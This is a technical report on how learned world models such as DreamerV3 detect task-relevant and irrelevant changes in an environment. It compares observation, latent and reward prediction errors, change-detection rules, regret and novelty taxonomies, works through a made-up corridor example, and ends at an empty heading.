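# Task-relevant and irrelevant prediction error in learned world models

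## World models, prediction errors and how a change is detected

A world model learns from experience to predict an environment's next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and the agent's action. Agents use world models to plan, or to practise in simulation instead of in the real environment. Engineers can also use them to detect changes in the environment. If a door locks or a motor wears out after training, for example, the model's predictions become less accurate. The prediction error measures the difference between what the model predicts and what happens, and a jump in it is a reason to halt the agent or retrain it.

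Prediction error covers everything the model predicts, and much of that is irrelevant to the agent's task. New wallpaper can produce more error than a locked door. Researchers have therefore tried measuring error in the image, in the model's compressed description of the image, and in the reward. Each measure responds strongly to some changes and barely to others.

### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward, at every step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. The return from step t is the discounted sum

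Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

and the value function gives the return the agent expects from each state under its current policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies five steps ahead is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590 now. Value is the quantity that tells a costly change from a harmless one, because it registers only what affects future reward.

### How DreamerV3 learns a world model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) presented the DreamerV3 algorithm in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* and ran it on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that serves as the policy. Much of the work on detecting change uses DreamerV3 or its predecessor, DreamerV2.

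At each time step, the world model first updates its recurrent history hₜ, a vector that summarises the past, from the previous history, latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). A dynamics predictor then uses hₜ alone to produce a probability distribution over the current latent state, p(zₜ | hₜ). This distribution, called the prior, is the model's prediction of the latent state before it uses the new image xₜ.

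When the image arrives, the encoder, the network that compresses an observation, combines it with the history to produce the posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The latent state zₜ is a sample from the posterior and consists of discrete variables, each taking one of a fixed set of codes. Three other networks take hₜ and zₜ as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward, and the continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on.

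One loss trains all of these parts at once:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred is small when the model gives high probability to the actual image, reward and continue flag cₜ. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If the posterior gives one code a probability of 1, the divergence is 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the prior gave that code a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 nats when the prior gave it 0.1. The stop-gradient operator sg treats whatever it encloses as a constant, so L_dyn pulls the prior towards the posterior. L_rep, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent states easier to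 predict. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, summarises the same objective as an error in predicting the observation plus a penalty for the gap between posterior and prior.

The max(1, …) in this loss switches the KL terms off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, which stops the model from making its latent state trivially predictable by emptying it. A monitor that uses the clipped loss therefore cannot detect any change that keeps the divergence under 1 nat. The unclipped divergence does not have this limitation. Both have an upper limit, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior and the posterior to prevent spikes in the KL terms. In the smallest model, each latent variable has 16 codes, so no code can have a prior probability below 0.01/16, and one variable can contribute at most about 7.4 nats, whatever the image.

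The image also dominates what the latent state contains. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) stopped either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. This reliance on reconstruction is good for learning, but it has drawbacks as well as benefits for detecting changes, because a latent state that must support reconstructing the whole image tends to include irrelevant details, such as wallpaper, along with relevant ones, such as a door.

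The actor and critic train on latent trajectories generated by the world model, not on raw images. These trajectories have a horizon of about 15 steps, and the critic estimates all reward beyond it. In the real environment, the actor picks each action from hₜ and zₜ with no lookahead. The agent can therefore act without decoding an image or predicting a reward, so a detector that needs either output has to run the corresponding head itself. Comparing the prior with the posterior takes less computation because it requires no decoder.

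### Where each error arises

Observation prediction error is the gap between predicted and actual sensor readings, but researchers compute it in ways that are not interchangeable. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, roll DreamerV3 forward 15 steps, take the absolute difference between each predicted and measured sensor value, and average over steps and then sensors. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, test a one-step version on DreamerV2. They average the pixel differences between an image decoded from the prior and one decoded from the posterior. The camera image enters that calculation only through the encoder, so anything the encoder drops cannot raise the score.

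Latent prediction error arises a stage earlier, between the prior and the posterior. Its measure, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)], is called latent surprise and is the same divergence that appears in L_dyn.

Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward and the reward head's output, so it is available only once the reward arrives. Temporal-difference (TD) error is the reward plus the critic's discounted value for the next state, minus its value for the current state. It is nonzero when a step turns out better or worse than the critic predicted. Ensemble disagreement measures how far apart the predictions of several models trained on the same task are, so it requires an agent with several such models, but it is available before the outcome is known. The remaining candidates modify these quantities by weighting an error by its effect on value or by splitting it up by object.

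### From an error to an alarm

The simplest way to detect a change is to set a threshold on prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach keep a rolling mean and standard deviation for the observation error and the reward error, and count it as a change when either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean. They track both because rewards can be sparse or delayed, and observation error doesn't measure a change's effect on the task. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues set the threshold at five standard deviations from the normal reconstruction error, but they use it to reject corrupted camera images rather than to detect lasting changes.

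A threshold of three standard deviations can still produce frequent false alarms. If errors were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would cross it with nothing wrong. On a robot that runs at 20 steps a second, as Domberg and Schildbach's model car does, that would mean a false alarm about every 18 seconds. Real errors are neither independent nor normally distributed, so this figure is only a guide.

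Statisticians describe a change detector's performance by its false-alarm rate and its detection delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the mean time to a false alarm while the environment is unchanged. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues measure it from the first step on which the agent could have observed the change, which is a fairer test because no detector can register a locked door that the agent has not yet reached. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but raises the false-alarm rate. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), one procedure detects a shift 60 samples late, and an attempt to detect it sooner causes a false alarm at sample 112.

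A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the change is higher than a randomly chosen score from before it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Any of these figures can mislead on its own. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues compared their method, which uses latent surprise, with RIQN, a detector built on an ensemble of predictors. On a pole-balancing task with increased damping, RIQN raised the alarm after 1.66 steps on average, against 25.0 for latent surprise. But RIQN's AUROC there was 0.520, barely above chance, and its false-positive rate on the unchanged task was as high as 68%, so it would often have raised an early alarm even without the change.

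Detecting small but persistent changes calls for a rule that combines errors across steps. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of excess error, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k). At each step it adds the standardised error zₜ (here the number of standard deviations above normal, not the latent state), subtracts a fixed slack k, and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 8, an error that stays two standard deviations above normal adds 1.5 per step and triggers the alarm on the sixth step, whereas a rule that checks each error separately against a limit of three standard deviations would never detect it.

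Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, runs CUSUM with these settings on DreamerV3's dynamics loss. The loss drifts while the agent is still learning, so a fixed baseline would cause false alarms. Yang instead standardises each reading against the last 100 readings. In three runs on a simulated walker whose gravity suddenly doubled, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, which is two to ten readings at one every 100 frames. For an alarm within two readings, the error has to average about 4.5 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 1.3 for ten readings.

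Yang reports no false alarms before the shift, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. On the schedule Yang gives for the main experiments, the agent runs for about 40,000 frames before the change, or about 400 readings, and the three runs share one starting checkpoint. The sliding baseline also has a drawback, since it adjusts to a slow change in the world as readily as to slow learning. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

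All of these rules have parameters that someone must choose. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues object that choosing them requires some idea of the anomalies to come, which a detector of unforeseen changes cannot assume. Their tuning of RIQN supports this objection, with settings of 0.1 on the control tasks and one ten-millionth or less on the Atari game Freeway. Their own method needs no hand-set threshold because it compares latent surprise with a bound that the world model computes from what it would infer with its history blanked out.

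### The corridor example

No threshold will reliably detect a change that barely affects the score. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of their model car. The reward fell by around 20% as the car slipped and spun, but the average observation error stayed low, probably because the large error in angular velocity was averaged with smaller errors in the other quantities.

A made-up environment small enough to work through by hand allows a cleaner comparison of the signals. An agent stands at a door in a corridor and sees a 64 by 64 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1. The image's 4,096 pixels divide up as follows.

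| Part of the image | Pixels | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 3,000 | Constant |
| Door | 4 | Opens when the agent pushes it |
| Lamp | 4 | Flickers at random from step to step |
| Sign | 4 | On or off at random for a whole episode, with no effect on anything |
| Everything else | 1,084 | Constant |

A reward of 1 lies five steps beyond the door. With a discount of 0.9, the state at the door is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. A detour reaches the same reward in 15 steps and is worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206, so a trained agent pushes the door. If the agent's world model has learned everything learnable about the corridor, the only things it cannot predict are the lamp and the sign at the start of an episode.

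Three changes then test each signal. Repaint shifts every wallpaper pixel by 0.1 without changing the rewards or the effects of actions. Under Lock, the door stays shut when the agent pushes it, so the four door pixels differ from their predicted values by 0.8 and the detour becomes the best route. Under Sign rule, the door is locked only when the sign is on, and pushing it then ends the episode with no reward. The sign is still lit in some episodes and dark in others, as in training, so the images look normal until the agent pushes the door in an episode with the sign on.

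## What makes a change matter to the task

Locking the corridor's door seems to matter to the task, while repainting its walls seems not to. A change can matter by altering the value the agent would get if it acted optimally, which action is best, or the return from the agent's current policy. A change often does some of these but not others.

### Value, best action and regret

Regret is the reward the agent loses by acting on its old policy instead of the best policy for the changed environment:

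regret = V* − Vπ

V* is the value of the best policy and Vπ is the value of the old policy, both measured in the changed environment. Under Lock, the best achievable value drops from 0.590 to 0.206 because only the detour still reaches the reward. An agent that keeps pushing the door gets 0, so its regret is 0.206. Its return has fallen by 0.590, but adapting can recover only 0.206 of that.

The table gives the values at the door for the three changes from the previous section and three new ones. *Shortcut* opens a two-step route to the reward, away from the agent's usual path. *Swap* locks the door and unlocks another one equally close to the reward. *Longer corridor* moves the reward from five steps beyond the door to ten. The sign is on in half of the episodes.

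| Change | Best value (0.590 before) | Best action | Old policy gets | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint | 0.590 | Push | 0.590 | 0 |
| Repaint, if the new paint makes the agent stand still | 0.590 | Push | 0 | 0.590 |
| Lock | 0.206 | Detour | 0 | 0.206 |
| Sign rule | 0.398 | Push only if the sign is off | 0.295 | 0.103 |
| Shortcut | 0.810 | Shortcut | 0.590 | 0.220 |
| Swap | 0.590 | Push the other door | 0 | 0.590 |
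| Longer corridor | 0.349 | Push | 0.349 | 0 |

The Shortcut change causes a regret of 0.220 on every trip, although the agent's return stays the same and nothing on its usual path looks different. The Swap change leaves the best achievable return the same, but the agent loses its entire return. The Longer corridor change lowers the agent's return by 0.241 but causes no regret, because the agent is already acting optimally.

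A change is consequential if it alters the value the agent can obtain or the action it should take. Every change in the table is consequential except Repaint, a cosmetic change that alters appearance but not rewards or task dynamics.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that introduces sudden changes into small grid worlds with doors and keys. The paper sorts these changes by how they affect the length of the shortest solution. A barrier novelty makes it longer, for example, when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, such as when the door no longer needs a key. A delta novelty leaves the length the same but can change the steps, such as when a different key opens the door. The scheme assumes that the rewards stay the same.

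Lock is a barrier and Swap is a delta. By length alone Repaint would be a delta too, so the category can hold both the least and the most damaging changes in the table. In their baseline experiment, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys, then made the other key the right one. The agent used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns without a world model. Its old policy then scored only 0.05 more than an agent acting at random, and it needed about 300,000 more steps to level off at a reward of about 0.8. A shortcut may cause no drop in reward, and an agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching a key for a door that is already unlocked.

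### Cosmetic changes that break a policy

The second Repaint row is plausible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by editing the emulator's memory. Some variations recolour objects and others simplify the play. About 130 people practised one game each, then played the original and one variation, and average scores rose on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. Deep agents trained on 200 million frames of the originals mostly did much worse on the variations. Even IMPALA, which held up best, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The earlier *HackAtari* (2024) found the same pattern with PPO agents, whose scores dropped on every variation tested, while human scores rose on all but one.

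Those figures combine the effects of recolouring and gameplay changes. The two effects can be seen separately in agents that receive a list of objects extracted from the image. Blüml and colleagues found that recolouring barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance badly.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle, even though the task doesn't require it. In one variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as easy to see and return as before, but an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle now misses it.

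A cosmetic change is therefore harmless only if the policy doesn't depend on the old appearance. Cosmetic and consequential changes also need different remedies. After Lock, the agent needs a new route, whereas after Repaint it only needs to recognise the corridor again and can then follow its old route.

### World, observation and agent novelty

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates what has changed in the world from what reaches the agent. A world novelty is a state of the world whose difference from everything in the agent's experience exceeds a threshold. The threshold and the measure of difference are both chosen for the task. An observation novelty is sensor input that meets the same test. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match its input to any state it knows, or flags the input as new.

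World, observation and agent novelty can each occur without the others. A door that locks while the agent is elsewhere is a world novelty but not yet an observation novelty. A camera glitch in a familiar room is an observation novelty even though the room hasn't changed. If the agent sees a locked door and treats it as an ordinary one, there is no agent novelty.

The framework also distinguishes world regret, which compares the agent's action with what an oracle that knows the true state would do, from perceptual regret, which bases the comparison only on sensor data, for example by using the best agent with the same observations. A nuisance novelty is one whose world regret and perceptual regret differ significantly.

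World regret and perceptual regret differ at first under Sign rule. The first time a lit sign locks the door, the oracle takes the detour, but an agent with only its images and past experience has no reason to. World regret is therefore 0.206, while perceptual regret is about zero. After a few such episodes, an agent can learn the pattern from its experience, so perceptual regret rises to match world regret.

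*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022), which applies the framework to video, uses "nuisance novelty" more loosely to mean novelty that is irrelevant to the task. Its example is a dancer in a shirt of a colour the system has never seen. The paper also gives the formal definition, but the two definitions don't always agree. If a new shirt causes no regret of either kind, Boult and colleagues class it as a managed novelty, not a nuisance. The rest of this report uses the formal sense.

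Boult and colleagues also studied the gap between prediction error and regret in CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent uses a fixed internal model to simulate each push one step ahead, then picks the better one. The researchers tested it in worlds whose physics differed from the model's, and measured its reward and the error in its predicted states.

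When the push was stronger or weaker than in the model, the prediction error grew with the mismatch, but the agent balanced the pole as well as before, except at extremes where no agent could succeed. A constant sideways force also raised the prediction error, and it lowered the reward. The sideways force changes which way the agent should push, while a stronger or weaker push usually doesn't, probably because the agent has only two actions and needs only to rank them correctly. A robot that has to choose exact forces would have less room for error.

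Changing the push strength alters the dynamics but not the best action or the attainable reward. It still raises prediction error, so a threshold on that error would halt the agent unnecessarily.

### Controllable and reward-relevant information

Whether a change matters depends partly on which feature of the environment it affects. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides information by whether the agent's actions influence it and whether it is relevant to reward. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard formal model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) The paper gives the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight.

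| | Bears on reward | Doesn't bear on reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The curtain | A bird that the curtain scares away |
| **Uncontrollable** | The weather | A plane crossing the sky |

Only the curtain matters for choosing an action. Leaving out the weather may seem wrong, since it affects how much sunlight comes in, but the omission is safe under two conditions. The weather must evolve independently of everything the agent controls, and its contribution to the reward must simply add to the rest. The return then splits into two sums:

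Σ γᵗ rₜ = Σ γᵗ (reward from what the agent controls) + Σ γᵗ (reward from the weather)

The second sum is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect how policies rank. If the agent in the corridor received extra reward on sunny days whatever it did, a change in the weather would change the agent's value but cause no regret.

Wang and colleagues note cases where the conditions fail. A sailor cannot control the wind, but it affects how the boat responds to steering, and a driver cannot control a traffic light, but it determines whether the driver should go.

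In the corridor, the door is controllable and bears on reward, and the lamp is neither. During training the sign is like the lamp. Under Sign rule, it works like a traffic light. The agent still can't control it, but it now determines whether the agent should push the door. A change to the environment can therefore move a feature from one cell of the division to another. This is a risk for world models trained to keep only the controllable, reward-relevant part, as Wang and colleagues' model is. The division is also hard to learn from data. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) credits their method with separating relevant from irrelevant components, but reports high variance and only moderate performance when distractions are present.

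### Task, policy and horizon

Whether a change matters to the task also depends on the rest of the environment. Suppose a rockfall blocks the detour while the door still works. The best value stays at 0.590, the agent's regret is 0, and its observations are the same as before. If the door later locks, the agent loses the remaining 0.206 because of the rockfall.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study robots in which an actuator that the current task hardly uses can weaken without changing anything the robot observes, even though the next task may depend on it. They call a change dormant when the old policy would produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories with or without it. Data collected by running that policy then carry no information about the change, however long the robot collects them. Their method sends test movements to individual actuators and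 compares each response with the responses expected from a healthy actuator and a faulty one. It runs these tests before the next task is known, because waiting would leave little time to recover.

How much a change matters also depends on the agent's policy. An agent that always took the detour would have a regret of 0.385 before Lock and none after it, because Lock makes that policy the best one.

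The horizon affects how much a change matters in two ways, through the discount and through how long the change lasts. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.860, and an agent that keeps pushing the locked door has a regret of the same size. With a discount of 0.5, a reward 15 steps away is worth almost nothing, so the detour is worth 0.00003 and Lock hardly matters.

The effect of duration is clearest in accumulated regret. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines dynamic regret as the gap between the best policy's value and the agent's, summed over episodes. Under Lock, this regret grows by 0.206 per trip until the agent adapts. The paper also uses a variation budget to measure how much an environment changes. The budget adds up all changes in rewards and transitions, including those that don't increase the agent's regret.

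Researchers have found better ways to count changes in bandit problems, which have no states. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) proves a limit on regret that depends only on how often the best arm changes. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021), Suk and Kpotufe discount even a change of best arm if it is too brief to add much regret. They call an arm unsafe once its total shortfall against the best arm, over some stretch of n rounds, reaches √(Kn), where K is the number of arms. A significant shift occurs when no safe arm is left.

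The corridor becomes a bandit if each trip is a round and the door and the detour are the arms. The detour becomes unsafe early on, while the door still works. After Lock, the total shortfall from pushing the door grows by 0.206 a trip and reaches √(2n) when n is 2/0.206², or about 47 trips. A door that jams for 20 trips and then works again never reaches that limit, so the jam doesn't count. The 47-trip limit suits noisy rewards, which take many rounds to compare. In the corridor, a single failed push shows that the door is locked, so a shorter limit would make more sense.

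### Judging relevance before adapting

One objection is that regret depends on the best value after the change, which an agent can't calculate until it has learned the changed environment. The agent would then know whether the change was relevant only after adapting, too late to help it decide whether to adapt.

Boult and colleagues concede part of this, since their framework assigns regret as a score after the fact. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, strengthen the objection by proving that when the reward or transition probabilities of a single state-action pair change, updating the value function can take time almost proportional to the number of states. The result describes the worst case and assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about computational difficulty. Even an agent that knew exactly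 what had changed might therefore need a long calculation to find out how much reward it would lose. Updating the value function is considerably easier when a state-action pair is added, so an agent that knows about a new shortcut may be able to work out its value comparatively quickly.

But an agent can decide that a change deserves attention without knowing the exact regret. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm doesn't know in advance when shifts will occur or how many there will be. It drops arms that look bad, replays them at random times, and compares the total rewards of pairs of arms. An arm's shortfall against any other arm can't exceed its shortfall against the best arm in each round, so a large gap between two arms is enough to show that the change matters. The algorithm's regret stays within logarithmic factors of the limit they prove for an idealised procedure that always knows which arms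 are safe. The proof shows that a few trials can take the place of full adaptation in bandits, but an agent in an environment with many states can't replay every discarded option in so few trials.

The objection still holds for an agent that makes no trials. An efficient learner soon concentrates on the best actions and rarely tries others, so *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) forces it to keep trying a small set of actions, chosen so that any detectable change shows up in at least one of them. More frequent trials shorten the detection delay but reduce reward.

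In the corridor, suppose the shortcut opens off the detour, and the agent takes the detour on one trip in 20 to check for it. The agent loses 0.385 on each check, or an average of 0.019 a trip. Without the checks, it loses 0.220 on every trip after the shortcut opens, for as long as it keeps to its usual route. The agent can't detect this loss from prediction error on that route, because all the model's predictions there are still correct.

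## Error in predicting raw observations

The usual measure of observation prediction error for images is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual pixel values. Every pixel has the same weight, so the error from missing a change depends on how many pixels the change alters and how strongly, regardless of how much the change matters for the agent's task.

### Where squared error comes from

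World models such as DreamerV3 learn by making their recorded experience as probable as possible. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, sets out the derivation for an earlier Dreamer. Computing the probability of all the images and rewards exactly would mean summing over every possible sequence of latent states, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

ln p(images, rewards | actions) ≥ E Σₜ [ln p(xₜ | sₜ) + ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − KL(posterior ‖ prior)]

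Here sₜ is the latent state and E averages over latent states drawn from the posterior. The first term is the reconstruction term. To turn it into a pixel error, assume that the image's D pixels are independent once the latent state is known, and that each follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the decoder's output x̂ᵢ with the same variance σ². The probabilities of independent pixels multiply, so their logarithms add:

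−ln p(x | s) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + (D/2) ln(2πσ²)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the factor 1/(2σ²) is the same for every pixel, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the summed squared error.

The equal weights therefore come from the assumption of equal variance. If the door's pixels had a smaller variance than the wallpaper's, an error at the door would count for more, but someone would have to know beforehand that the door matters. Variances learned from data wouldn't show this, because they would reflect how noisy each pixel is. Wallpaper that never changed during training would get a tiny variance, and Repaint would then score even higher.

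This sum includes thousands of pixels but only one reward. With a variance of 1 for both, failing to predict a reward of 1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while Repaint adds 15.

### Scores in the corridor

Repaint shifts 3,000 pixels by 0.1, so its summed squared error is 3,000 × 0.01 = 30. Lock leaves four pixels wrong by 0.8, which gives 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. The lamp adds error in both cases. If each of its four pixels is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which gives an error of 4 × 0.25 = 1 at every step, however long the model trains.

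| Change | Error added | When it appears | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint | 30 | Every step | 0 |
| Lock | 2.56 | When the agent pushes the door | 0.206 |
| Swap | 2.56 | When the agent pushes the old door | 0.590 |
| Sign rule | 2.56 | When the agent pushes and the sign is on | 0.103 on average |
| Shortcut | 0 | Never, on the usual path | 0.220 |

Lock's error stands out from the lamp's, but any threshold low enough to catch Lock also flags Repaint. Repainting 256 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, would produce the same error as the locked door. Summing the errors over time, as CUSUM does, widens the gap, because Repaint adds 30 at every step and Lock adds 2.56 only at a push.

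Changing the error formula can reverse this ranking without fixing the problem. If the detector raises each difference to the fourth power instead of squaring it, Repaint scores 0.3 and Lock scores 1.64, because higher powers favour a few large differences over many small ones. But a repaint with a shift of 0.8 would then outscore Lock by 750 to 1. The formula can change how much area and contrast each count towards the score, but the detector cannot determine from either whether the door was worth opening.

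### One bad sensor among many

Robots often predict joint angles, speeds and forces instead of images, and researchers commonly average the errors. Averaging over many sensors can hide a large error in one of them. Suppose N sensors have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, and one sensor's error jumps by δ. The average rises by δ/N, while its normal fluctuation is s/√N, so the jump measured in standard deviations of the average is

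(δ/N) / (s/√N) = δ / (s√N)

A jump of ten standard deviations in one sensor's prediction error is obvious in that sensor. Averaged over four sensors, it is still five standard deviations, but over 20 it is only 2.2, below the usual threshold of three. Over the corridor's 4,096 pixels, it would be 0.16. If the sensors' errors tend to rise and fall together, the average fluctuates more and the jump is even harder to see. The socks on Domberg and Schildbach's model car are a likely example.

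Checking every sensor separately avoids the dilution but raises more false alarms. With 20 independent sensors and a limit of three standard deviations on each, chance alone would set off at least one alarm on about one step in 19, compared with one in 370 for a single alarm. Raising the limit to about 3.8 standard deviations restores the original rate, and a jump of ten would still easily exceed it. For a robot with a few dozen sensors, this is clearly better than averaging. It doesn't help much with images, because Repaint would set off 3,000 separate alarms if the wallpaper's normal error is small.

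### What reconstruction does to the latent state

The same arithmetic applies during training. Suppose a video played on the corridor's wallpaper, shifting each pixel by about 0.1 from what the model would otherwise predict, and the latent state could encode either the video or the door but not both. Encoding the video would reduce the loss by about 30, while encoding the door would reduce it by at most 2.56, so training on pixel error would favour the video.

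Li tested this with Dreamer on three simulated control tasks, using three random seeds and a million steps per run. The comparison agent had no decoder and was trained with a contrastive objective, which rewards a latent state for picking out the true future image from among others. On plain backgrounds, the two agents performed about equally. With coloured balls bouncing in the background, the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the tasks, and Dreamer levelled off far lower on the one with a running cheetah. With natural video backgrounds, Dreamer made little progress on any task, and the contrastive agent did much better on all three. Li reports these results as learning curves. The experiment is small and uses an older version of Dreamer.

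*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the newer DreamerV3 on the Distracting Control Suite, which plays natural videos behind a simulated body, changes the body's colour and moves the camera. After 500,000 steps, on background videos not seen in training, DreamerV3 averaged a return of 277 over six tasks, while the paper's own method, VIBES, averaged 701. VIBES trains its latent state to predict rewards and the next latent state, without reconstructing images.

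DreamerV3 and VIBES also differ in architecture, so it is more informative to compare VIBES with a copy of it that Freed and colleagues trained with pixel reconstruction. The copy averaged 417. It scored 700 points lower than VIBES on catching a ball in a cup (144 against 844) and 570 lower on reaching a target with an arm, but only slightly lower on the running cheetah, and it scored higher on the walking task (639 against 574). Freed and colleagues leave open when reconstruction stays competitive. This may depend partly on pixel area, since a ball or a target covers much less of the image than a walker's body.

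### Masking the background

If equal weights cause the trouble, changing only the weights should reduce it. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, ran that experiment on latent action models, which learn from video without action labels. One network compares two frames and infers a short code for whatever action happened between them, and another predicts the next frame from the current frame and the code. The standard loss is the squared error over the whole frame. Fechner and colleagues multiplied each pixel's error by a mask Mᵢ, which is 1 on the agent's body and 0 elsewhere:

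L = (1 / Σᵢ Mᵢ) × Σᵢ Mᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

The masks came either from the simulator or from SAM 2.1, a general-purpose image segmentation model, and the two sources worked about equally well. With the whole-frame loss, the model's predicted frames reproduced the agent, the background video and the camera shake almost perfectly. With the masked loss, the agent stayed sharp but the background became a blurred texture.

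To measure what the codes contained, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict the true action from each code. An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average action. They also trained policies from the codes and scored each policy as a share of the expert's performance. The figures below use the simulator's masks.

| Benchmark | Loss | Recovery error, plain | Recovery error, distractors | Policy score, plain | Policy score, distractors |
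|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 4 tasks | Whole frame | 0.297 | 0.511 | 24% | 8% |
| | Agent only | 0.205 | 0.206 | 51% | 38% |
| Meta-World, 10 robot-arm tasks | Whole frame | 0.074 | 0.309 | 85% | 64% |
| | Agent only | 0.082 | 0.088 | 83% | 84% |

On Meta-World, distractors quadrupled the whole-frame model's error in recovering actions but hardly affected the masked model. The masked model also took the mask as an extra input and compared frames further apart, but removing only the masked loss more than doubled its error. With the mask, a code of 64 numbers recovered actions as accurately as a code of 256 without it.

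This is good evidence that training on pixel error fills a small code with background. It is weaker evidence about detecting change, because the mask covers the agent rather than everything relevant to the task. In the corridor, an error measured only on the agent's body would be 0 for both Repaint and Lock, since the door lies outside the mask. A mask on the door would give 0.64 for Lock and 0 for Repaint, but drawing it requires the same advance knowledge as choosing the variances.

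### How much the waste costs

A large enough world model can store irrelevant detail and still perform the task well. Freed and colleagues tested two robot-arm tasks set in front of photographed indoor scenes, with one scene per episode. They took frames from many episodes and looked up each frame's nearest neighbours in latent space. In DreamerV3, 41% of the neighbours shared the frame's background, compared with 6% to 8% in VIBES and about 1% for a latent state that ignored the background completely. DreamerV3 still scored 607 on lifting a cube and 851 on turning a tap, statistically level with VIBES, which scored 562 and 757 with a third as many parameters. A DreamerV3 with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105.

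*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) shows what may go wrong when a world model's capacity runs short. Its test environment has no rewards and shows a geometric shape over random video. Actions change the shape's form, size and colour, but its position is random at every step, so remembering the position does not help prediction. A small probe network could read the position almost perfectly from DreamerV3's latent state, but the shape was largely lost after the model had imagined 15 steps ahead.

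Removing the decoder doesn't guarantee a better latent state. In Li's experiments, a third agent learned by predicting the encoding of a future image, also without reconstructing pixels, and the bouncing balls kept it near its starting performance on all three tasks. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) points out that TD-MPC2 also learns without reconstruction, but its encoder still takes in corrupted pixels.

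### The case for pixels

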